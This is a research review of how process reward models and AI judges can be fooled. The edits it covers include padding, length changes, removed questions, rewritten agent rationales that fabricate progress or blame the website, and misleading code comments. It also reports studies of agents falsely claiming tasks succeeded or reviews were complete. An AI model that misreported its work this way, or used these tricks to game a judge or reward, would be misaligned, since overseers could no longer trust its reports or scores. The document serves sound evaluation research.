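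Correlation can miss this problem. Suppose every solution has five steps and receives three restatements, each scored 0.9. A correct solution with a mean of 0.90 stays at 0.90 while the flawed one rises from 0.50 to 0.65, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25. But each new mean is 5/8 of the old one plus a constant, so the Pearson correlation doesn't change. The losses in the table must therefore come from something else, such as solutions of different lengths, restatements with different scores or changes in the scores of later steps.

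### Is reordering just noise?

Shihab and colleagues offer a second theorem for edits such as reordering. It treats the effect of the edit as random noise with a mean of zero, unrelated to both the original score and correctness. Then

ρ(S′, Y) = ρ(S, Y) × σ / √(σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and τ that of the noise. The noise spreads the scores out without changing how they vary with correctness, so the correlation shrinks.

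For Math-Shepherd, reordering cut the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. Noise unrelated to correctness would need a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores to cause this drop. Shihab and colleagues' plots of the scores suggest a different explanation. After reordering, the scores of corrupted solutions drifted upwards while those of correct solutions stayed roughly in place. They take this as the pattern the theorem predicts, but the theorem assumes that the noise is unrelated to correctness, and this effect favours wrong solutions.

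### Rewording, mismatched questions and false assumptions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four kinds of edit should not change the score, and four change the question or the reasoning in ways that should lower it. The researchers scored each solution by its lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and by its last step score for Skywork. The table gives the mean change in this score.

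| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording and changes in verbosity moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The checking may make the PRMs look slightly more stable than they are. GPT-4o verified that each reworded solution was equivalent to the original, but people inspected only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5 and discarded the faulty ones, so their inspection could remove only large shifts. This probably makes little difference because the averages are so close to zero.

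Detection of real faults was much less consistent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM lowered its scores for some solutions with a false assumption from nearly 1 to nearly 0 but barely changed its scores for many others. Some of those assumptions may be harmless, and a PRM that doesn't lower its score for an unused assumption hasn't clearly made a mistake. In one example, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step of a remainder problem without changing the rest of the step.

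The results for unrelated questions are hard to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, with most of its drops near 0.8, and that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM largely missed it. But their averages show a larger drop for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Until this discrepancy is resolved, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two is better at detecting that a solution answers the wrong question.

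### Why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks both stable and inflated

Tiwari and colleagues found that extra words lowered Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores by 0.01 on average, while Shihab and colleagues found that extra steps inflated the same model's scores in 47.6% of cases. These results can both be true because the studies differ in what they edited, how they combined step scores and what they counted as a change.

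Tiwari and colleagues made existing steps wordier, so the number of scores stayed the same, whereas Shihab and colleagues added new steps, each with its own score.

The aggregation rules then treat those new scores differently. Take a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, and insert three restatements scored 0.9 before the last step. If the original steps keep their scores, the solution's score changes as follows:

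| Aggregation rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.141 | 0.103 |

Under the minimum rule, which Tiwari and colleagues used for this model, a solution's score is the score of its weakest step, so adding restatements could raise it only by making the PRM rate the weakest original step more highly. Under the mean, restatements could also raise the score by scoring above the average of the original steps.

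The thresholds also differ. Shihab and colleagues count a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 as inflation because it is a 15% increase, but it falls well inside the 0.1 band that Tiwari and colleagues describe as stable. A solution that starts above 0.91 cannot count as inflated, because the maximum score is 1. About half of the solutions in *EST-PRM* contain a planted error, so many probably started with low scores, where a small rise counts as inflation.

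The wording of a step seems to have little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores, but padding can raise the mean score. Neither study tried both edits under both rules, so it is unknown how much of the 47.6% comes from averaging alone. Recomputing the *EST-PRM* results with the minimum would show this, and would need no new model runs if the step scores were saved.

### Choosing an aggregation rule

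The right rule for combining step scores into one score for the solution depends on what the step scores mean. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, argue that the product or the minimum suits a PRM whose scores are probabilities that each step is correct. They argue that if each score instead estimates the chance of success from that step onward, the last score already covers the whole solution. Consistent with this, the last score worked best in their experiments for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on labels from people or language models.

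*EST-PRM* used the mean for all five PRMs, which fits neither recommendation but has some support. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the minimum for picking correct solutions, though it kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof.

The mean is riskier when a model trains on the score. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical multiple-choice questions, using a PRM's scores of its reasoning as the reward. With the mean, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell. They point out that adding high-scoring steps can reduce a flawed step's effect on the mean. With the minimum, average accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%.

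Using the minimum step score prevents only that shortcut. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on PRM scores, using the minimum step score for one PRM and the last step's score for the other. The scores rose towards their maximum, but the model still failed nearly every problem.

The product has the opposite weakness to the mean. Every score below 1 shrinks it, so deleting a step tends to raise it even if the argument needed that step. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how often this changes which solution a PRM selects. He took pools of 32 solutions to the same problem, replaced one solution with a copy of another from which he had deleted a step, and applied several rules to the same step scores. Averaged over seven judges and two problem sets, the selection changed more often under the product than under the other rules, by 9.6 percentage points against the geometric mean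 (which corrects the product for length), 10.1 against the minimum and 12.7 against the last step.

For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the difference was small. On 397 grade-school problems, the selection changed 12 times under the product and 7 times under the geometric mean. On 302 harder problems, it changed 17 and 11 times, respectively. Chance could explain both differences.

In the unedited pools, the two rules led this PRM to different solutions on 121 of 500 grade-school problems. Each rule led to a correct answer on 447 of the 500, so the number of correct final answers shows no difference between the rules.

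### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models from the Skywork and RLHFlow families. The scores barely changed when they deleted the question and left only the solution, but changed more when they swapped in a different question or altered the numbers in the original. For the process reward models, they used the score of the last step.

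Selection accuracy held up almost as well when the question was removed or replaced. When a small Skywork PRM chose the best of 16 solutions by a strong mathematics model, the chosen answers were right 66.5% of the time on average over four problem sets. The figure was 66.1% without the question and 65.4% with a wrong question. However, the mathematics model scored 64.4% with no selection, so selection with the correct question added only 2.1 points.

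A weaker solver gives a clearer test. A small Llama model got 24.8% of problems right on its own and 33.0% when an RLHFlow PRM picked the best of eight solutions. Removing the question from the PRM's input lowered accuracy to 31.1%, losing about a quarter of the gain. Substituting a wrong question lowered it to 23.2%, which is worse than no selection.

These findings seem to conflict with the average drop of 0.20 that Tiwari and colleagues report for Skywork when the question is missing, but they used a larger Skywork model and different solutions. Also, a drop that affects all the solutions to a problem about equally lowers their scores without changing their order.

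Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question. A more charitable explanation is that a written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and makes its goal plain, so a PRM can reconstruct most of a missing question. A wrong question does more harm because it contradicts the solution.

An agent's steps often leave out more information about the task than mathematical steps do. For example, the hotel agent's payment step doesn't show that the user wanted to spend at most €120 a night. A judge that gave an agent's action the same rating with and without the user's request would therefore be more worrying than a PRM that does the same with a mathematical problem.

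### Longer steps and a correction for length

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, looked at the scores of the steps themselves, so their evidence is closer to ratings of single actions. They lengthened steps either by repeating a step's text within the step or by having a language model rewrite it in more words, with instructions to keep any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% had kept their meaning.

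The longer versions tended to score higher. Zheng and colleagues plot score against length but give no average shift, so the size of the bias is unclear. In PRM-BiasBench, by contrast, extra words slightly lowered the scores of both PRMs.

Their correction uses a second, smaller network that learns to track length. To stop it from learning about the content, they scramble its input with random noise. The corrected score is

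g × (r − c) − α × ℓ

where r is the PRM's score, g is the second network's output (between 0 and 1), ℓ is the length in tokens, and c and α are constants. In the full version, the researchers also train the PRM and the second network together, penalising the PRM if its scores correlate with length.

Suppose a short and a long version of a step both have r = 0.90. The short one has g = 0.30 and 50 tokens, and the long one has g = 0.50 and 150 tokens. With α = 0.0001 and c = 1.1:

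- short version: 0.30 × (0.90 − 1.10) − 0.005 = −0.065
- long version: 0.50 × (0.90 − 1.10) − 0.015 = −0.115

At c = 1.1, the correction favours the short version by 0.05. But the formula removes a preference for length only if c is high enough, and 1.1 is not always the best setting. For solutions from one of the tested models, accuracy was highest at c = 0.7. At that setting the short version scores 0.055 and the long one 0.085, so the correction favours the long version.

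To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues had PRMs choose among 16 solutions to each problem, eight originals and eight lengthened copies. They scored each solution by its lowest-rated step. On competition problems with solutions from a large Llama model, a version of the correction without joint training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's choices from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.4%. The full version raised the accuracy of a PRM they had trained themselves from 44.8% to 49.2% on the competition problems.

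The correction helped weaker solvers less. The full correction raised accuracy on competition problems by 0.2 points for one and 1.0 for another. With the simpler version, one PRM's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 42.0%. Too large a penalty greatly reduces accuracy. Raising α to 0.1 cut it to 38.8% on the same problems where the full version had reached 49.2%.

The shorter choices are weak evidence, because the correction subtracts points for length and half of each pool was padded. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, but they don't isolate the bias. A lengthened copy normally has the same final answer as its original, so choosing the original over the copy wouldn't improve accuracy. The gains must come from choosing different solutions, and the shorter solutions to these problems may simply have been right more often.

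Still, the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM suggest that small average shifts can matter. When several solutions have nearly equal scores, a difference of 0.01 can decide which one is selected. A PRM's ratings can look stable in a study, yet its top-scoring solution can change when a developer changes how it handles length.

The direction of a length bias also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models that score whole answers, using concise and verbose solutions to grade-school problems. One model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but 56.2% when it was verbose. For an older model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. A fixed penalty for length would help the older model and make the newer one worse.

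### What final-answer labels leave untested

*EST-PRM* labels solutions as correct or wrong based on their final answers. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step counts as correct, so a PRM that rightly gives that step a low score correlates less with the labels. If a solution contains a planted error, every step counts as wrong, including the good ones before the error.

We therefore can't tell from the experiment which step scores moved. If confident words raised a PRM's score for the step with the planted error, averaging over eight or ten steps could hide the increase. Shihab and colleagues had the errors planted, so a follow-up could compare the faulty step's score with and without "Clearly," in front of it. This would be worth doing because, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), PRMs often give high scores to wrong steps that look plausible.

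Steps after the error are less suitable for such a test because they inherit the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the solution up to each step instead of each step in isolation.

*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) provides evidence on single steps, though not from edits. The study had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps of mathematics as sound or unsound and compared its verdicts with human labels. In the first fifth of a solution, the model passed slightly more steps than people did, but in the last fifth it passed 59.9% while people passed 92.1%. It was also too harsh on steps of more than 200 characters, by about 30 percentage points, and on restatements late in a solution, by 43.9 points.

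This is the opposite of the length bias in *CoLD*, and a judge that rates restatements this low would probably resist the padding in *EST-PRM*. But these steps were not edited, and the longer ones also tend to come later and be more complex. To separate length from position, researchers could insert the same restatement early and late in a solution, or lengthen a step without moving it.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini how its verdicts had differed from the human ones and had it grade new steps. The feedback made it more lenient, which narrowed the gap between its pass rate and the human pass rate from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. But its accuracy on a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so it had hardly improved at telling them apart.

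## Edits to an agent's explanations and formatting with its actions unchanged

An agent's step includes an action, such as a click or a tool call, that is separate from what the agent writes about it, so researchers can rewrite the explanation and leave the action unchanged. This is harder with a line of mathematics, where the explanation is the work and rewording it can easily change the reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa et al., 2026) reports the most direct experiment in rewriting an agent's explanations this way, but its judges rated each whole run as a success or failure and did not rate single steps.

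### Two agents that explain themselves differently

The first experiment used two web-browsing agents built on the same model, GPT-5-mini. One was told to describe any problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. On 50 tasks, such as booking and shopping, the two agents had nearly the same true success rate. But one judge, GLM-4.1V, overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and another, GPT-4o, overestimated it by 22.9 points.

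Some of that excess is probably ordinary leniency. In the main experiment, GPT-4o judged runs with their original rationales and accepted 29% of the failed ones and 92% of the successful ones. If half of an agent's runs succeed, a judge with those rates overstates its success by about 10 points without any manipulation. Comparing the two agents with each other is fairer, and the confident one got substantially higher judged success rates.

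That comparison still has a confound, because telling an agent how to explain itself can change what it does. When a page fails to load properly, an agent that treats problems as minor may continue where the other agent would go back and try again. Its failures may then leave fewer signs in the screenshots, and the judge could be responding to that. Nearly equal success rates don't rule this out, because two agents can fail equally often in different ways, and with 50 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

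### Rewriting the rationales after the run

To remove the confound, Khalifa and colleagues took finished runs and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the rationale at every step:

- original run: (o₁, c₁, a₁), (o₂, c₂, a₂), …
- edited run: (o₁, c′₁, a₁), (o₂, c′₂, a₂), …

Here o is what the agent observed, c is its rationale and a is its action. Only c changes. The run was already over, so the new text could not affect how it ended, and the correct verdict stayed the same. (A step's value, by contrast, can change when its rationale does.)

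They made five kinds of edit:

- Competence boosting makes the agent sound confident and decisive.
- Reflective reasoning makes it sound slow and careful.
- Progress fabrication reports achievements that never happened.
- Environment blaming invents faults in the website to excuse the agent.
- Task reinterpretation redescribes the task so that the agent's actions seem to fit it.

The first two should change only the style, provided the rewriting model followed its instructions. The other three add misleading content.

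In one run, the task was to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March. The agent clicked 31 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the run a failure because of the wrong date. In the edited version, the agent's rationale included a claim that the site had confirmed 30 March. Gemini judged this version a success, although the clicks and screenshots were the same.

The main experiment used 800 runs on 659 web tasks. Of these, 300 came from AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in 2025 to test automatic judges of web agents. The other 500 were new. The judges were nine models that can read images, and each received the task, the actions, the rationales and the screenshots.

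### False content and confident style

The study reports the effect of an edit in three ways:

- flip rate = share of runs judged failures before the edit that are judged successes after it
- absolute change = false positive rate after the edit − false positive rate before it
- relative change = absolute change / false positive rate before the edit

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. The table shows how much fabricated progress raised it for four of the judges.

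| Judge | Rate before edit | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | +7.5 points | +117% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | +7.5 points | +48% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | +27.3 points | +94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | +36 points | +86% |

According to the paper's abstract, manipulated reasoning can inflate false positive rates by up to 90%. This must be a relative increase, since none of these judges' rates rose by close to 90 percentage points. But 90% is not the maximum, because o4-mini's rate more than doubled. Its relative increase was so large because it originally accepted only about 23 of 360 failed runs, and the edit added about 27 more. After the edit, it still accepted less than half as many failed runs as GPT-4o did before any edit.

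Averaged over all nine judges, fabricated progress caused the most bias and reflective reasoning caused little. Competence boosting typically added 5 to 10 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, blaming the environment added 7.8 points, slightly more than fabricating progress.

A confident style can mislead a judge even when the agent makes no false claims. One task asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2021. The agent found only the sale of an office complex and told the user so. Claude Sonnet 4 first judged this a failure. After competence boosting was applied to the agent's explanations, the judge praised the agent's systematic search and analysis and rated the run a success.

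The judges' F1 scores on unedited runs did little to predict these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o scored nearly the same, at 85.5 and 85.0, but fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by more than three times as many points as Claude Sonnet 4's.

The rewriting instructions refer to failed runs, so the study probably didn't edit successful ones. Even so, GPT-4o's success-or-failure verdicts must have become worse at separating the two. Before the edit, it accepted 92% of successful runs and 29% of failed ones, a gap of 62 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Afterwards it accepted about 56% of failed runs, so even if it accepted every successful run, the gap would be only 44 points. If GPT-4o had given numerical ratings instead, a stricter cut-off might have recovered some of the loss.

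Fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it saw images and by 17.5 points when it received written captions instead, so poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the effect. Agents that call tools usually receive their observations as text, so the smaller figure may be more relevant to them.

### Warnings, rubrics and missed successes

Khalifa and colleagues warned the judge in its instructions that the agent's thoughts might be misleading, and told it to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. With the warning, fabricated progress raised the false positive rate by 3 points instead of 7.5 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by 18 instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 32 instead of 36 for Pixtral-12B.

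They also tried a rubric method called WebJudge, in which the judge first lists the key points a successful run must cover and then checks each one. It helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. A judge with a list of requirements can still accept the agent's claim to have met them without checking the evidence.

The warning made judges miss real successes, and so did the more drastic remedy of deleting the rationales. The stronger remedies cut flip rates by up to 30 to 40% in relative terms, but they also lowered recall, the share of successful runs that a judge accepts, by 10 to 20 percentage points. Deleting the rationales from unedited runs lowered o4-mini's recall by over 13 points. An honest rationale can help a judge understand why the agent clicked on something.

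The study's published rates imply 440 successful runs and 360 failed ones. In a set like this, losing 10 points of recall means rejecting 44 more successes. Lowering the increase in GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 27 to 18 points prevents about 32 false acceptances, but only if every failed run contains fabricated progress. The warning would probably do more harm than good when measuring an honest agent's success rate. It may still be worth using in training, since accepting fabricated progress teaches the agent to fabricate more.

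More computation helped somewhat. Fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate for failed runs by about 93% with a majority vote over 4 judgements, and by 84% with a vote over 32. These must be relative increases, because a judge that already accepts 29% of failed runs can't accept another 93 percentage points. The small improvement from more votes would be expected if most of the error is bias rather than random.

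A warning can also stop a judge from using correct information. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested newer judges that could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. They added a sentence to the judge's instructions saying that an expert had already found the run a success or a failure, whichever contradicted the judge's usual verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sentence overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. With a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews, these figures fell to 5% and 12%.

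The sentence was not part of the agent's rationale, so the effect sizes don't apply to edited rationales. Brown and colleagues placed it among the agent's own messages midway through the run, which is closer to editing a rationale, and there it shifted verdicts about half as much.

### Noise and labels

A flip rate computed only from runs the judge first failed includes rerun noise. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline run 30% of the time. If it fails the run on the first reading, it still has a 30% chance of accepting the same unedited run on the second, which would count as a flip. The change in false positive rate avoids this problem because chance flips in the two directions cancel on average.

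For GPT-4o, the flip rate and the rise in false positive rate give similar results. GPT-4o rejected about 255 of the 360 failed runs before the edit, and it accepted 41.8% of those, or about 107, once fabricated progress was added. Its false positive rate rose by 27.3 points, a net increase of about 98 accepted runs. So fewer than ten verdicts can have changed from success to failure, and noise is probably a small part of the result.

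Neither measure separates an edit's intended effect from the effect of being rewritten by Claude. *Gaming the Judge* reports no neutral rewrite as a control. The reflective reasoning edit comes closest, since the same model wrote it. It had a much smaller effect than fabricated progress, so false content has an effect beyond that of rewriting. The 5 to 10 points from a confident style are harder to interpret, because some of them could come from smoother prose.

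Brown and colleagues used stronger controls. They had each run judged three times with the added sentence and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. In a separate test, where the judge marked which types of error a run contained, they included a placebo of the same length. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the placebo, so the judge was responding to the claim.

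Majority voting removes most of the noise from clear cases but not from borderline ones. If a judge is right about a run 95% of the time, a majority of three is wrong less than 1% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 22% of the time, so the verdict can easily flip without any edit. Researchers can measure the remaining noise by judging the unedited runs a second time in the same way, then subtract that flip rate from the flip rate for edited runs.

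The labels in *Gaming the Judge* are another weakness. GPT-5 labelled the 500 new runs, and one person checked its labels on 50 runs. They agreed on every run, but the precision and recall figures for the other models in that check imply that only two or four of the 50 runs were successes, compared with 55% of the full set. The check is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 recognises failures, but almost no evidence that it recognises successes. GPT-5 was also shown the original rationales, which may have influenced its labels.

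### Editing one rationale at a time

These results are only indirect evidence about a step-value judge. A judge rating a whole twenty-step run reads twenty edited rationales, and false claims in one can support those in the next. A judge rating one step has only a single edited rationale to mislead it, but will concentrate on that rationale, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in a whole run.

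A single-step version of the experiment would change one rationale, hide everything that happened later and ask for a number. Take the step where the hotel agent types 13 and 14 March instead of 12 and 13. The judge receives the user's request, the run up to that point and the step itself, with one of three rationales:

- the original, which says only that the agent will enter the dates
- a confident version, which says that the agent has carefully matched the dates to the request
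- a neutral version of the same length as the confident one, which restates the request

The judge rates each version several times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the neutral version serves as the placebo. The experiment should also include good steps, such as the filter for free cancellation, to test whether confident rationales narrow the gap between the ratings of good and bad steps.

Hiding the later steps matters because a judge that knows the booking failed may mark down the date step for that reason, whatever the step's rationale says. The agent's later rationales could also contradict the edited one, for example by mentioning the wrong dates.

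Researchers also have to decide whether the judge sees the page that results from the action. If it does, it can check the claim against the dates on the screen; otherwise it can only compare the typed dates with the request. Developers use judges both ways, and the bias may well be larger when the judge doesn't see the page, so a study should test the arrangement the developer will use.

### Longer code and renamed variables

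Far fewer studies examine the length and formatting of actions than rationales. The closest evidence comes from judges that rate code, which resembles an agent's actions when the agent works by writing programs.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed all comments from the 2,000 solutions, edited them in six ways that did not change the programs' behaviour, and asked six judges whether each solution was correct.

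One edit inserted functions that the program never calls. The effect of adding a single unused function varied by judge. GPT-4o accepted fewer Python solutions, both correct (from 84.7% to 77.7%) and incorrect (from 36.9% to 32.8%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of both. *Judging the Judges* found the same kind of disagreement between judges over padded chat responses.

Moon and colleagues then gave Python solutions with up to eight unused functions to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap in the table is the difference between the two acceptance rates, in percentage points.

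| Unused functions | Average length of correct solutions | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 43.2 |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 38.4 |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 43.2 |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 34.8 |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 33.1 |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 36.0 |

Adding eight unused functions raised Gemini's acceptance rate by 9.7 points for correct solutions and 16.9 points for incorrect ones. The extra code made Gemini more lenient, by about 13 points on average, and somewhat worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates narrowed by about 7 points.

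Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the edit doesn't isolate length. The unused functions are working solutions to other problems, so they also make the program more complicated. A judge may also have trouble finding a bug among the unused code, and accept the program because it found no fault. Padding the program to the same length with blank lines or plain comments would help separate these explanations.

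Another edit replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings. Gemini then accepted 84.3% of correct Python solutions, up from 79.7%, and 48.2% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. Longer random names had a stronger effect. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient. Random names of every length are equally meaningless, so loss of meaning alone can't explain why longer ones had a larger effect.

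As with the web agents, false content had a larger effect than style. Comments that misdescribed what the program did changed accuracy by 15.3 points, averaged over judges and languages, compared with 4.3 for renamed variables and 3.1 for one unused function. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java solutions without the false comments and 59.8% with them. One of the other edits added a comment declaring the code correct, which is a claim of success rather than a change of style.

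Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and reason through them, without running the code, before giving a verdict. For incorrect Python solutions, the average effect of the six edits fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, and for correct ones it fell from 5.2 to 4.2. But overall accuracy on unedited solutions fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge rejected many more correct programs. Khalifa and colleagues found much the same drawback with warnings.

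All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on coding tasks rather than as judges. Some of its edits kept the code's meaning, and others added misleading text. Misleading comments again caused the largest drop in performance, 20%, but reasoning models such as GPT-5 lost at most about 3% on average across the edits.

### Telling a judge that code is long or well formatted

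In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), judges compared two code responses, one correct and one incorrect. The experiment left the code unchanged and added a note describing each response, for example calling the first detailed and the second concise. Its evidence on length and formatting is therefore less direct than it first seems. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small general model, chose the first response on code-generation tasks.

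| Note about the first response | Chosen when correct | Chosen when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Confident tone | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 30.2% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 64.0% | 20.2% |
| Long and detailed | 57.6% | 19.8% |

The judge favoured responses with a note about confidence or step-by-step reasoning and disfavoured those with a note about length or formatting. The confidence note added about 9 points in both columns, so it shifted the judge towards the first response without making the judge worse at telling correct code from incorrect code.

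These percentages may rest on a minority of the pairs, because a general Qwen judge in the study gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. A code-specialised judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, did so about 99% of the time, and its choices shifted in the same directions with the two notes that can be compared most directly. When the first response was correct, it chose that response 61.0% of the time with no note, 73.8% with the note about step-by-step reasoning and 54.7% with the note about formatting.

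The results from Zhao and colleagues show how judges react to labels, which may differ from how they react to the features themselves. For example, a judge that scores a response lower when told it is long might still score long code higher when it reads the code itself.

### Tool calls

There is even less evidence for tool calls. KC defines an edit that pads a trajectory with repeated steps but gives no results for it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the length or formatting of an agent's tool call and measures the change in a judge's rating of that step.

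Such an experiment would be easier to control than one on rationales, because no language model has to rewrite anything. A program can list the fields of the hotel booking form in a different order, spread the call over several lines or write out a default option. The program can then confirm that the tool receives the same request and returns the same result.

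## False claims that the task succeeded or failed

False content moved judges more than style did, in both rewritten rationales and misleading code comments. The most direct kind of false content is a false claim about the outcome. The hotel agent might write that the room is booked when the payment failed, or the judge might read a note claiming that an expert has already judged the run a failure. Experiments on these claims have measured verdicts on whole runs, not ratings of single steps, because agents usually report an outcome only in their last message.

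### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs from τ²-Bench, in which agents from eight model families changed flights, issued refunds and fixed phone problems for simulated customers. A program compared the final state of each simulation with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these (36%), which Advani calls false successes, the agent's closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. Another 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. Advani assigned the labels by matching text patterns, and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5%.

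The other benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in that field, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (76%). Advani left out two agent designs that always reported success and runs that stopped without a report.

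Newer models also overclaim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems. They counted a file as read if the agent received at least one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share varied by model, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

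Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. For ordinary use, they cite a 2026 analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not of all sessions.

### Judges that read the agent's report

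For about 300 of the τ²-Bench runs, Advani asked five judges whether the agent had completed its task. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. Each gave a verdict and a confidence, which Advani converted into a failure score between 0 and 1.

Advani measured how well each judge separates false successes from real ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The highest AUROC across all judges and prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That judge scored 0.632 when given the benchmark's own list of expected actions.

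The runs did contain usable information. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, though it had the advantage of labelled examples from the same benchmark. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54, but this is weak evidence against the judges. Every run in that test had failed, and the AUROC measured whether the judge gave higher failure scores to the runs that falsely reported success than to the other runs. A judge that correctly gave every run the same high failure score would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

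### Why confident runs look better to a judge

A low AUROC shows that judges miss false successes, but not that the agents' claims misled them. To test whether they did, Advani compared false successes with honest failures in τ²-Bench. Runs in both groups failed, so an accurate judge should give both high failure scores. Instead, the judges scored the honest failure higher in 70% to 82% of pairs. For the three judges with reported averages, failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with language admitting failure than for runs with confident language.

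The language may not have caused this gap, because the runs also differ in what the agents did. An agent that admits failure may have stopped early, while one that claims success may have completed everything except one detail. A judge that sees the actions could reasonably give the second agent a lower failure score.

Two of Advani's results suggest that the language does not fully explain the judges' preference for false successes. Removing the explicit markers of failure from the honest runs left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.25 to 0.36. The 70% to 82% range also covers all five prompt conditions, so the judges favoured the false successes even in the condition where they saw none of the agent's prose, only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.

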